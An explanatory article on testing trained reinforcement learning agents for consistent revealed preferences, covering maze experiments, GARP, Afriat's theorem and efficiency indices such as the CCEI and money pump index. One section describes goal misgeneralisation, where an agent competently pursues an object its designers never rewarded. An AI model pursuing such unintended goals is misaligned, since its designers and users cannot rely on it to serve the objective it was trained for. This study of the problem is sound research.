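# Testing whether trained reinforcement learning agents have consistent revealed preferences

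## What would revealed preferences be in a reinforcement learning agent?

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that infers preferences from choices. An economist who knows what a shopper bought, and what else the shopper could have afforded at the time, can check whether a single stable ranking of goods would account for every purchase, without guessing the ranking in advance. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves at a task by trial and error while a numerical score tracks how well it is doing. The agent also makes choices, and the economist's check can be applied to them because it does not require a human chooser. The result would be harder to interpret, partly because an engineer designed the score used to train the agent, and the agent's preferences may not match that score.

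### A maze with one rewarded object

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents in randomly generated mazes on 8 by 8 grids. Each maze contains an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The state is the whole situation at one moment, here the positions of the walls, the cross and the agent. The agent receives it as a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. An action is one of four moves (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall changes nothing. After each move the environment issues a reward, which is a number. Reaching the cross yields +1 and ends the episode, and every other move yields −0.1. The episode also ends if the agent has not reached the cross after 200 moves.

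The return is the total reward over the episode. An agent that reaches the cross on its fifth move collects four penalties and one prize, so its return is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. On the eleventh move the return would be zero, and an agent that wanders for all 200 moves ends on −20. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 the five-move route is worth about 0.31 instead of 0.6. Discounting and the step penalty both favour short routes.

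A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, or assign probabilities to them, based on what it observes. In these mazes, a neural network computes the policy using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the agent acts, and the algorithm records what happens and adjusts the weights to make high returns more common. The algorithm works only from sampled steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. It has no map of the maze and no formula for the reward. Brown and Young ran each stage of training for three million steps.

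After training, the researcher can freeze the weights. A network without memory will then always produce the same action probabilities for the same image. Freezing matters for any test of consistency because, if the weights kept changing during the test, a conflict between an early choice and a later one might only show that the agent had learned something in between.

Training algorithms differ in what they adjust. A value-based agent learns to estimate the future return of each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) is the standard example. Each update moves an old estimate towards a new one that includes the reward just received. Suppose the agent's estimate for moving right from some square is 0.5. It moves right, receives a reward of −0.1, and is now next to the cross, where its best estimate is 1.0. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate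 is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8, so the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way from 0.5 to 0.8. Over many steps, these updates pass information about the cross backwards through the maze, one square at a time.

A policy-gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities directly rather than deriving its actions from estimates. After the agent plays some episodes, the algorithm makes an action slightly more probable in a given state if it led to a higher return than usual, and slightly less probable if it led to a lower one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Brown and Young used, also limits how far one batch of experience can shift the policy. PPO normally trains estimates of the usual return alongside the policy, but the agent doesn't use them to choose actions, so deleting them after training would not change its behaviour.

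Engineers who train reinforcement learning agents seldom ask what the agents prefer. Rawat attributes this to a difference between two research cultures. Economists observe behaviour and try to recover the objective behind it, whereas reinforcement learning researchers take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy for it. Testing a trained agent for revealed preferences means studying it as an economist would. The simulator gives the experimenter a large advantage over most economists, who have to work with whatever purchases shoppers happen to make. The experimenter can place a frozen agent in any number of situations, in any order, with very little effort.

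### Samuelson's check

Earlier economists explained purchases by utility, which they took to be an amount of pleasure. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure that amount, and argued that economists should make do with rankings of better and worse. The theory still risked being empty. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that when economists who said people maximise their satisfaction were pressed, they could only answer that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction, which amounts to "people do what they do" once the word utility is removed.

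In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). By his own account, the idea came to him while arguing with a teacher about the shape of indifference curves, the lines that join equally good bundles of goods. He saw that observing prices and quantities in two situations could be enough to refute the claim that a consumer was maximising anything. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain that a consumer reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y by choosing x when y was also available, for example because y cost less. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that the consumer never reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

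Suppose a shopper spends 10 euros a week on apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs 1 euro and a loaf 2, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves.

| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples, four loaves | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Four apples, two loaves | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other basket and had 2 euros left over. The first week's purchase therefore reveals a preference for the bread-heavy basket, and the second week's reveals a preference for the apple-heavy one. No fixed ranking that puts more food above less can produce both purchases.

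The economist checks only whether the shopper's choices are consistent with each other, not whether the shopper ought to prefer bread or apples. This makes the method attractive for an agent whose objective is in doubt, because the tester can find out whether the agent could have an objective without knowing what it is. Later economists extended the check from pairs of choices to chains of them, which led to the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that choices satisfying GARP always fit some utility function. GARP is therefore the only consequence of utility maximisation that such data can show (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

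Whether a machine can have preferences depends on what the word means, and economists and philosophers still disagree about that. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind and that a machine has none, although its behaviour may still look like choice from a ranking. Functionalists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places between the two, identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour, whether in people, animals or machines. Samuelson himself does not clearly support the behaviourists. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, concludes from Samuelson's early papers that he favoured an approach that kept utility as a ranking from about the middle of 1938, and that it is misleading to portray the young Samuelson as determined to abolish utility.

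The check is the same on all these readings, but they differ in how they describe an agent that passes. For a reinforcement learning agent, the behaviourist reading is the safe starting point because it requires no claims beyond what the choices support. Brown and Young take this approach. They put a trained agent into mazes that contain two objects, run 100 episodes for each pair, and count how often the agent reaches each object first. The resulting frequencies are, by definition, its preferences between the two. They count the object reached as the choice, rather than each move, which is sensible because a step to the left reveals little unless one knows what is there.

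### Why the training reward does not settle it

An obvious objection is that we don't need to infer an agent's preferences from its choices. The agent was trained on a reward function that an engineer wrote, so it must prefer whatever earns reward.

But the reward affects the agent only during training, by changing its weights. Once the weights are frozen, the agent in the maze receives only an image. If a researcher then reversed the reward function, so that the red cross subtracted a point instead of adding one, the agent would make the same moves. What the agent pursues depends on its weights, and many different settings of the weights would have earned the same reward.

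Three agents trained in mazes that contain only a red cross could learn different goals. One heads for crosses of any colour, another for red things of any shape, and the third for any object. All three take the same routes to the red cross and earn identical returns, so training cannot favour one over another. In a maze with a red ring and a black cross, the first would go to the cross and the second to the ring, while the third could go to either. Brown and Young make the same point about their own agents, whose behaviour with new pairs of objects is "unconstrained by the training objective". They add that there was no reason in advance to expect coherent preferences over such pairs. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent in unfamiliar surroundings competently pursues something its designers did not intend.

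Even in familiar mazes, a trained agent may also fall some way short of maximising the reward function, which describes what the designer was scoring. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign that something has gone wrong.

The designer's reward, the agent's value estimates and its revealed preferences are worth distinguishing because they can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a value-based agent trained on red crosses is put in a maze with a red ring on its left and a black cross on its right. The designer's reward function gives no reward for either object, only for a red cross. The agent might estimate a value of 0.5 for moving left and 0.3 for moving right. Both estimates are badly wrong as predictions of return, because every move in this maze has a reward of -0.1 and neither object offsets that. The agent still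 goes left, and if it reaches the ring first in most mazes with this pair, its behaviour reveals a preference for red rings over black crosses.

The reward function belongs to the environment, while the value estimates are predictions inside the network and may be inaccurate. A revealed preference is a relation between outcomes that an observer infers from the agent's choices, and it covers only the outcomes on offer. In a value-based agent, the estimates determine each move, but the network computes them afresh for every image, so the agent may favour the ring in one maze and not in another. Looking inside the agent is therefore no substitute for observing its choices across many situations. This is even clearer with PPO, where the value estimates play no part in choosing actions.

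### Consistency, return and goals

Three properties are easy to run together here, and a line on each is enough to separate them.

- Consistent choice: an agent always reaches the blue ring before the red cross, wherever they lie, although only the cross earns reward.
- High return: an agent in a single unchanging maze has memorised "right, right, down" and reaches the cross by the shortest route every time.
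- Goal-directedness: an agent finds another way to the cross after someone has walled off its usual corridor.

An agent can earn a high return without having consistent preferences. If the experimenter replaces the cross with a ring, the agent with the memorised route will walk to the ring instead, so its apparent preference depends on where the objects are placed. The agent that prefers the blue ring makes consistent choices but earns a very low return.

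The standard argument for linking consistency to goals concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. A dealer can trade with her until she holds the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the argument needs special assumptions, including that it is always worth paying something for a preferred stamp, whatever trades came before. Still, anyone pursuing an outcome must rank some results above others, and a circular ranking doesn't determine which result to pursue.

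The reverse inference is much weaker. Samuelson's classic example is a ball rolling down an inclined plane. It moves as if to minimise a certain mathematical quantity, and physicists find that description useful, but nobody credits the ball with deliberation. Fitting a maximisation is still informative. In the same lecture, Samuelson described models of the business cycle that no one can usefully relate to a maximum problem, and he complained that people argued over whether firms maximise profits without asking what observable difference it would make.

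Revealed preference tests address that complaint for consumers. For trained agents, the question is whether GARP and Afriat's efficiency index, which scores how nearly a set of choices satisfies GARP, can measure how goal-directed an agent is. The score would have to be high for agents that pursue some outcome, including one nobody intended, and low for agents that merely collected a good return in their training mazes.

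## How does a GARP test decide whether choices fit one utility function?

The test starts from a list of choices. Entry i records the prices on one occasion, pᵢ, and the bundle the chooser took, xᵢ, which lists a quantity for each good. Bundle j would have cost pᵢ · xⱼ on occasion i, which is the sum of each price times the matching quantity. The budget set for that occasion contains every bundle that would have cost no more than xᵢ.

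Comparing costs gives three relations between bundles.

- xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ. The chooser could afford xⱼ and took xᵢ.
- The preference is strict if pᵢ · xⱼ < pᵢ · xᵢ, so that xⱼ would have left money over.
- xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, with no further qualification, if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other. If the chain passes through other bundles, the preference is indirect.

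A utility function gives every bundle a number. It rationalises the choices if each chosen bundle has at least as high a number as every other bundle in its budget set. Suppose such a function exists and gives higher numbers to bundles with more of everything. If a chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ, its utility must be at least as high as that of xⱼ. If the preference is strict, its utility must be higher, because the leftover money would have bought a bundle with slightly more of everything than xⱼ, and the chosen bundle must have at least as high a utility as that one.

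*A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, compares the three axioms that use these relations. Under Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP), if xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle xⱼ, then xᵢ must have cost more than xⱼ when the chooser bought xⱼ. The strong axiom (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, extends this requirement to preferences revealed through a chain of choices. The generalized axiom (GARP) also follows chains but allows ties. If xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then xᵢ may have cost the same as xⱼ when the chooser bought xⱼ, but not less.

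GARP and SARP treat ties differently. Suppose two goods both cost 1, and a chooser with 4 to spend buys (1, 3) on Monday and (3, 1) on Tuesday. SARP rejects this because each bundle was affordable when the chooser bought the other. GARP accepts it because someone who likes the two bundles equally could choose this way. An agent that samples its actions from learned probabilities will sometimes do the same, and SARP would count its indifference as an inconsistency.

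### Running the test

The computation has three steps. The tester first fills in a comparison matrix with the entries

aᵢⱼ = pᵢ · xⱼ − pᵢ · xᵢ

A negative entry aᵢⱼ means that xⱼ was strictly cheaper than the bundle bought on occasion i, and a zero means it cost the same. The tester marks every pair (i, j) where aᵢⱼ is zero or negative, then takes the transitive closure by also marking (i, k) whenever (i, j) and (j, k) are marked. A marked pair (i, j) means that xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, and it is a contradiction if aⱼᵢ is negative.

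The simplest failure shows up when two choices are compared directly, without extending the comparison through a chain of other choices. A chooser with 8 to spend buys (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 3) at prices (1, 2). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 7. Both off-diagonal entries are therefore 7 − 8 = −1, so the bundles conflict, as the two baskets of apples and bread did, and all three axioms reject the choices.

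The chains matter in the next example, which has three goods. On each occasion the chooser spends 2 on a single unit of one good: good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1) and good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2). The comparison matrix is:

| | x₁ (good 1) | x₂ (good 2) | x₃ (good 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought x₁ at (2, 1, 3) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Bought x₂ at (3, 2, 1) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bought x₃ at (1, 3, 2) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

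No two bundles conflict, so the choices satisfy WARP. For instance, the chooser preferred x₁ to x₂ and could not afford x₁ when it bought x₂. Warshall's algorithm, the usual way to find the closure, tries each bundle in turn as an intermediate step. With x₁ as the intermediate step, x₃ leads to x₁ and x₁ leads to x₂, so the algorithm adds a mark from x₃ to x₂. With x₂ it adds a mark from x₁ to x₃, and with x₃ it adds one from x₂ to x₁. Now x₂ is revealed preferred to x₁ by way of x₃, so the chooser's preferences form a cycle, like the stamp collector's. GARP fails because x₂ cost only 1 when the chooser spent 2 on x₁.

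Warshall's algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of choices. Talla Nobibon and colleagues found an algorithm that needs a number proportional to the square. It sorts the bundles into groups within which every bundle leads to every other, and GARP fails exactly when a negative entry connects two members of the same group. For a thousand choices, that means about a million steps instead of a billion. Either is manageable, but a simulator can produce far more choices than any shopper, and the difference starts to matter with tens of thousands.

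The verdict depends only on the signs of the matrix entries. He and Hu (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* that any matrix with the same pattern of plus, minus and zero gives an equivalent test. A chooser that wasted a hundredth of its budget therefore gets the same failing verdict as one that wasted half, so economists usually report an index such as Afriat's alongside the test result.

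### Why two goods never need the longer check

With only two goods, the tester only needs to compare pairs of bundles, provided the pairwise check treats ties as GARP does. Any loop of preferences then contains two bundles that conflict with each other. Dziewulski and colleagues trace this result to Rose in 1958.

A drawing shows why for a loop of three. Suppose a is preferred to b, b to c and c to a, with no ties and no conflicting pair. None of these bundles can have at least as much of both goods as another. If a had at least as much of both as b, for example, the chooser could have afforded b when it bought c, because it could afford a, and b and c would conflict. Plotted with one good on each axis, the three bundles must therefore run from upper left to lower right. Say b is the middle one.

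The budget line through c has a below it and b above it. The segment from a to c also lies below that line, so b is above the segment. But the budget line through a has b below it and c above it, so b must also be below the segment. This is a contradiction, so no such loop exists. The same argument works whichever bundle is in the middle, because the loop can be labeled starting from any bundle.

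A two-good experiment is easy to draw and run, but it cannot detect an agent whose choices are consistent in every pair and still form a cycle when taken together. Detecting such an agent therefore requires at least three goods.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function must pass the test. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ must have at least as much utility as xⱼ. But if xᵢ was strictly cheaper than xⱼ when the chooser bought xⱼ, then xⱼ must have more utility than xᵢ, and no function can satisfy both conditions.

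The converse, which Afriat proved, is much less obvious. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, state the theorem as an equivalence. For a finite list of choices from ordinary linear budgets, these conditions are either all true or all false:

1. Some utility function rationalises the choices, and near every bundle there is a slightly better one.
2. The choices satisfy GARP.
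3. There are numbers φᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every occasion, such that φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢaᵢⱼ for every pair i and j.
4. A continuous, concave utility function that always increases with quantity rationalises the choices.

The inequalities in the third condition are called the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain that φᵢ can be read as the utility of the bundle chosen on occasion i, and λᵢ as the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought. Under each inequality, the utility of xⱼ can exceed that of xᵢ by at most the value of the extra money xⱼ would have cost on occasion i. For the two-good failure above, the inequalities are φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

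The hard step in the proof is getting from GARP to these numbers. Without ties, it takes only a few lines. Some row of the comparison matrix must have no negative entries. Otherwise, one could keep following negative entries from row to row until a row repeated, which would form a loop that GARP forbids. The bundle in that row is not revealed preferred to any other, so it can go at the bottom of the ranking. If the remaining bundles already have numbers that work, the bottom bundle can be given a φ low enough to respect the ceilings they set. Its own row is positive throughout, so a large enough λ will satisfy the inequalities in which it sets the ceiling. Starting with one bundle and adding the rest in this way produces all the numbers. Zeros in the matrix can make the choice of λ fail, because multiplying zero by a larger λ still gives zero. Fostel and colleagues handle them in two ways,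 by a more careful induction and by linear programming.

With the numbers in hand, one can write down a utility function:

u(x) = the smallest, over all occasions i, of φᵢ + λᵢ(pᵢ · x − pᵢ · xᵢ)

For the chosen bundle xⱼ, the Afriat inequalities ensure that no term is smaller than the one for occasion j, which is φⱼ, so u(xⱼ) = φⱼ. Any other bundle x affordable on occasion j has pⱼ · x ≤ pⱼ · xⱼ, so its term for occasion j is at most φⱼ. Since u(x) is the smallest of the terms for x, it cannot exceed φⱼ either, and no affordable bundle had higher utility than xⱼ.

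Because of this equivalence, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends GARP for testing AI systems, but warns that the utility function a system fits could still be terrible.

The data may also barely determine the constructed utility function. Suppose the chooser with 8 to spend had bought (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle would have cost 10 on the other occasion, so both off-diagonal entries are +2 and GARP holds. Setting φ₁ = φ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the Afriat inequalities and makes the bundles equally good. Setting φ₁ = 10, φ₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 5 also satisfies them but places the first bundle far above the second, and swapping the two bundles' values reverses the order. Fostel and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the constructed function for this reason. When every off-diagonal entry is positive, the data are compatible with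 any ranking of the chosen bundles.

The same two choices do restrict what a consistent chooser can buy next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes how to predict a new choice by listing the bundles that would keep the record consistent with GARP. Suppose both prices are 1 and the budget is 6, so that (2, 4) and (4, 2) each cost exactly the budget. If the chooser bought fewer than two units of the first good, the new bundle would have been strictly cheaper than (2, 4) at the earlier prices (2, 1), and the two choices would violate GARP. Buying more than four units would conflict with the choice of (4, 2) in the same way. A chooser that maximises one stable utility function must therefore buy between two and four units of the first good. This prediction could turn out false, and it doesn't depend on which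 utility function the tester picks.

### Concavity comes free

The theorem's fourth condition requires a concave utility function, while the first does not. A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities, so a chooser who likes two bundles equally never likes a half-and-half mixture less. Many real preferences are not like that. But if any sensible utility function rationalises choices from linear budgets, a concave one does too, so no finite set of such choices can show that the chooser's preferences are not concave.

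An agent whose utility is the larger of its quantities of two goods dislikes mixtures, so on a straight budget line it spends everything on the cheaper good. An agent whose utility is the sum of the two quantities has a concave utility function, and it also spends everything on the cheaper good. Their purchases can differ only when the prices are equal, and even then the second agent may buy a single good.

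When the budget is curved, choices can fit a utility function without fitting any increasing concave one. Suppose the agent can have any quantities x and y with x² + y² ≤ 100, and it takes (10, 0) on one occasion and (0, 10) on another. Utility equal to the larger quantity explains both choices, since 10 is the most the agent can get of either good, but no concave function that increases with quantity explains them. Each bundle was chosen from the same set, so the two would have to be equally good, and concavity would make their midpoint, (5, 5), at least as good as either. But (6, 6) was also available and has more of both goods than (5, 5), so it would be better than the bundles the agent chose.

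Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, turned this reasoning into a general test for budget sets that bulge outward. They replace each curved boundary with its tangent line at the chosen bundle and run GARP again. Choices that pass on the real budgets but fail on the straightened ones fit a utility function, but not a concave one.

### Budgets without straight lines

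A trained agent seldom faces prices and a fixed budget. In a maze with a limit on the number of moves, the walls determine which combinations of objects it can collect, and the boundary of that set may have any shape. The test still works without prices. Forges and Minelli describe each budget by a continuous function gᵢ that increases with quantity, is zero at the chosen bundle, and is zero or negative for everything available. The comparison matrix then uses aᵢⱼ = gᵢ(xⱼ), and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. The choices pass GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function rationalises them, although that function need no longer be concave. The method requires that the budget set include every bundle smaller than one it already contains, and that the choice lie on the set's outer edge.

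Because the test uses only the sign of gᵢ, the tester needs to know only whether each of the other chosen bundles lay inside the boundary, on it or beyond it. The test can also handle an agent with several constraints, such as limits on both time and fuel. Krishnamurthy notes that such an agent can be treated as having one constraint, whichever is tightest for the bundle in question.

Krishnamurthy studies a radar that adjusts itself while tracking a drone. The drone's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's settings as quantities, and the observer wants to know whether the radar is maximising some utility function. Afriat's test checks whether behaviour is optimal, which classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes when it recovers a reward or cost function from that behaviour.

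Menus with a handful of options need another version of the matrix. He and Hu set out one due to Cosaert and Demuynck (2015), in which an option counts against a bundle if it contains at least as much of every good:

aᵢⱼ = the smallest, over the options b on menu i, of the largest shortfall of b compared with xⱼ in any good

If the entry for menu i and xⱼ is zero or negative, menu i offered a bundle with at least as much of everything as xⱼ. If the entry is negative, menu i offered a bundle with more of everything. Suppose an agent picks (4, 1) from a menu that also offers (2, 3), then picks (1, 3) from a menu that also offers (5, 2). Neither chosen bundle appears on the other menu, but they can still be compared. Since (2, 3) has at least as much of everything as (1, 3), the first choice implies that the agent ranks (4, 1) at least as high as (1, 3). Since (5, 2) has more of everything than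 (4, 1), the second choice implies that the agent ranks (1, 3) strictly above (4, 1). The entries are 0 and −1, and the two choices together violate GARP.

When goods come only in whole units, ordinary GARP can report a violation even though the chooser is consistent. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a chooser who buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3). Each time the other good was cheaper by 1, so GARP fails. Yet a chooser with a budget of 3 who just wants as many units as possible could make these choices, because the 1 saved by buying the cheaper good would not have bought a second unit. In the earlier failure with prices (2, 1) and (1, 2), the 1 saved would have bought another unit of the cheaper good, so that violation stands even for whole units. Ordinary GARP remains valid if the chooser can spend the change on something divisible,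 even something the tester does not observe. Where everything is indivisible, as it is for agents that collect crosses and rings, *Afriat's theorem for indivisible goods* supplies a discrete axiom to use instead.

Some menus contain options that can't be ranked by size, such as a red ring and a black cross. Without a notion of "more", a function that gives every option the same number rationalises any set of single choices. Marcel Richter's 1966 congruence axiom avoids this problem by using every option the chooser would accept from each menu, instead of just one. Any option left out then counts as strictly worse than the accepted ones, and the tester again looks for loops. Dziewulski and colleagues also describe versions of GARP for any ordering the tester is willing to defend, such as preferring to receive the same sum of money sooner. The result then depends on that ordering as well as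 on the choices.

### What the test takes for granted

A violation shows that at least one of the test's assumptions is false, but the matrix does not identify which one. One assumption is that more is better. The usual procedure sets the budget equal to what the agent spent, so an agent that leaves half its money unspent can pass perfectly, even though a single such choice would fail if the test used the true budget. The tester therefore has to offer goods that the agent keeps wanting and check that it spends its full budget.

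The test also checks whether a single ranking fits all the choices, so a chooser whose tastes change can fail even if it always makes the best choice by its current tastes. Freezing an agent's weights prevents further learning, but the agent's preferences can still change with its situation. For example, it might want fuel only when the tank is low.

The tester fills in the comparison matrix using the bundles the tester knows were available. If the agent could have reached a bundle but had no way of seeing that it was there, the matrix still marks that bundle as rejected. The test therefore assumes that the agent could see all the bundles it could have reached. This is a mild assumption for human shoppers with a price list, but the tester has to make sure it holds for an agent that sees only part of a maze.

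## How is the size of a violation measured, and when does a pass mean anything?

Dean and Martin (2011) observe in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* that almost every long record of choices contains a revealed preference loop, so a failed GARP test is rarely informative. Economists therefore report how severe the failure was. They also need to check whether a pass is meaningful, because with some sets of budgets a chooser acting at random would usually pass.

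### Afriat's efficiency index

Afriat graded failures by demanding stronger evidence before counting a preference as revealed. Pick a fraction e between 0 and 1. Bundle xᵢ now counts as directly revealed preferred to xⱼ only if the chooser could have bought xⱼ with that fraction of the money it spent:

pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ e × (pᵢ · xᵢ)

The preference is strict if the left side is smaller. Lowering e removes comparisons, and at e = 0 any choices pass. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP or, if there is no largest such e, the limit that the passing values approach.

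The two-good chooser from earlier spent 8 each time and could have bought the other bundle for 7. At e = 0.9 the reduced budget is 7.2, so each bundle is still revealed strictly preferred to the other. At e = 0.875 the reduced budget is exactly 7 and both comparisons become ties, which GARP allows, so the CCEI is 0.875. In the three-good loop, the chooser spent 2 each time when the next bundle in the loop cost 1. The budgets have to shrink by half to remove that violation, so the CCEI is 0.5.

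Computing the index takes little work. The tester runs GARP at e = 0.5, raises e if the choices pass or lowers it if they fail, and keeps halving the interval. Twenty tests fix the CCEI to within a millionth. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact method in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. Its running time grows faster than the square of the number of choices but more slowly than the cube.

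### Four other indices

The stamp collector lost thirty cents to a dealer who knew her preferences. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, uses the same kind of trade to measure the size of a violation. An imaginary trader buys each bundle where it is cheap and resells it to the chooser at the prices the chooser paid. The money pump index is the trader's profit divided by what the chooser spent around the loop. In the two-good failure, the trader buys each of the two bundles for 7 and sells it for 8, making 2 in total, so the index is 2/16 = 0.125. In the three-good loop, the trader makes 1 on each of three sales worth 2, so the index is 3/6 = 0.5.

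Lowering e breaks a loop as soon as it removes the weakest comparison, so the sizes of the other comparisons don't affect the CCEI. The money pump index adds up the sizes of all the comparisons in the loop, so the two indices can disagree.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, raised a different objection, that Afriat's number gives little information about which choices caused the violations. He gave each occasion its own fraction eᵢ and looked for the fractions closest to 1 that satisfy GARP. His data came from 38 hospital patients who spent tokens on goods over seven weeks. The least consistent patient had a CCEI of 0.81. Varian's procedure, a shortcut that is not guaranteed to find the closest fractions, gave this patient 0.81 in week five, 0.99 in week six and 1 in every other week. A tester could use the same breakdown to find the mazes in which an agent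 chose inconsistently.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that satisfies GARP. It needs no prices, so it also works for menus of unrelated objects, but it does not distinguish small violations from large ones. Dean and Martin show this with two shoppers who each spend 10 at prices (2, 2) and then 10 at prices (3, 1). Shopper A buys (1, 4) and then (3, 1), while shopper B buys (2, 3) and then (3, 1). Removing one choice makes either record consistent, so both score 0.5, although A's violation is larger.

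Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a way to tell such shoppers apart by deleting individual comparisons instead of whole choices. Deleting a comparison costs what the chooser would have saved by taking the other bundle. The minimum cost index is the cost of the cheapest set of deletions that leaves no loops, divided by total spending. The cheapest deletion costs 2 for shopper A and 1 for shopper B, so their scores are 0.1 and 0.05.

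| | Two-good failure | Three-good loop | Difficulty of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI (1 is best) | 0.875 | 0.5 | Quick |
| Varian's index, averaged over occasions (1 is best) | 0.938 | 0.833 | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks index (1 is best) | 0.5 | 0.667 | NP-hard |
| Money pump index (0 is best) | 0.125 | 0.5 | Quick for the worst or mildest loop, hard for the mean or median |
| Minimum cost index (0 is best) | 0.063 | 0.167 | NP-hard |

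Of the five indices, only the Houtman-Maks index ranks the three-good chooser as the more consistent. The indices agree more closely on real shopping data. Dean and Martin compared several of them across 977 households, and every pair had a rank correlation of at least 0.80.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, proves that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard by turning any diagram of points and arrows into a shopping record. Each point becomes an occasion on which the chooser buys one unit of that point's own good for 2. On that occasion, the goods of the points its arrows lead to are priced at 1, and all other goods are priced at 3. The purchases then contain a loop wherever the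 diagram does, and the cheapest set of deletions corresponds to the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops. Finding the size of that set is a well-known hard problem. The three-good example is this construction applied to a triangle of arrows.

The money pump index is difficult for a different reason. A record of 26 choices could contain about 4 × 10²⁵ loops, and Echenique and colleagues suggested reporting the mean or median over all the violating ones. In a comment that shares the original paper's title, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues prove that both are computationally hard and propose the maximum and minimum instead.

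The Houtman-Maks index seems the hardest to compute in theory, since no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true one unless P equals NP. In practice, it has become much easier to use. Earlier exact methods needed a number of variables proportional to the square of the number of choices. He and Hu make this proportional to the number of choices by dropping the multipliers λᵢ from the Afriat inequalities and keeping a single number for each choice. Their program can handle large data sets.

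### What a score of 0.8 means

Researchers who report a CCEI of 0.8 usually add that the chooser wasted 20 per cent of its money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies the chooser could have got the same result for less money, and these researchers never specify the result. It can't be the chooser's utility, because no utility function fits the choices.

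Perhaps waste means spending more than necessary on the same bundles. Echenique tries this reading on a chooser who spends 1 on (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1), then 1 on (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The CCEI is 0.8, which would mean that 20 per cent was wasted. Buying both bundles at the second prices would have cost 1.8 instead of 2, a saving of 10 per cent. Buying each bundle at the other one's prices would have cost 1.3, a saving of 35 per cent. Neither calculation explains the 20 per cent figure.

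Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index has a clear meaning once it refers to a utility target on each occasion. Take a score of 0.9. There is then some well-behaved utility function under which the chooser could never have saved much more than 10 per cent on any occasion while reaching the utility it reached. And under every such function, there is at least one occasion on which it could have saved 10 per cent, or very nearly. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) expresses the same idea as a formula, which in terms of waste is

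1 − CCEI = the smallest, over all utility functions, of the largest share of a budget wasted on any occasion

For example, in the two-good failure, any utility function must rank one of the two bundles at least as high as the other. That bundle would have cost 7 when the chooser paid 8 for the other one, so the chooser could have saved an eighth of its budget.

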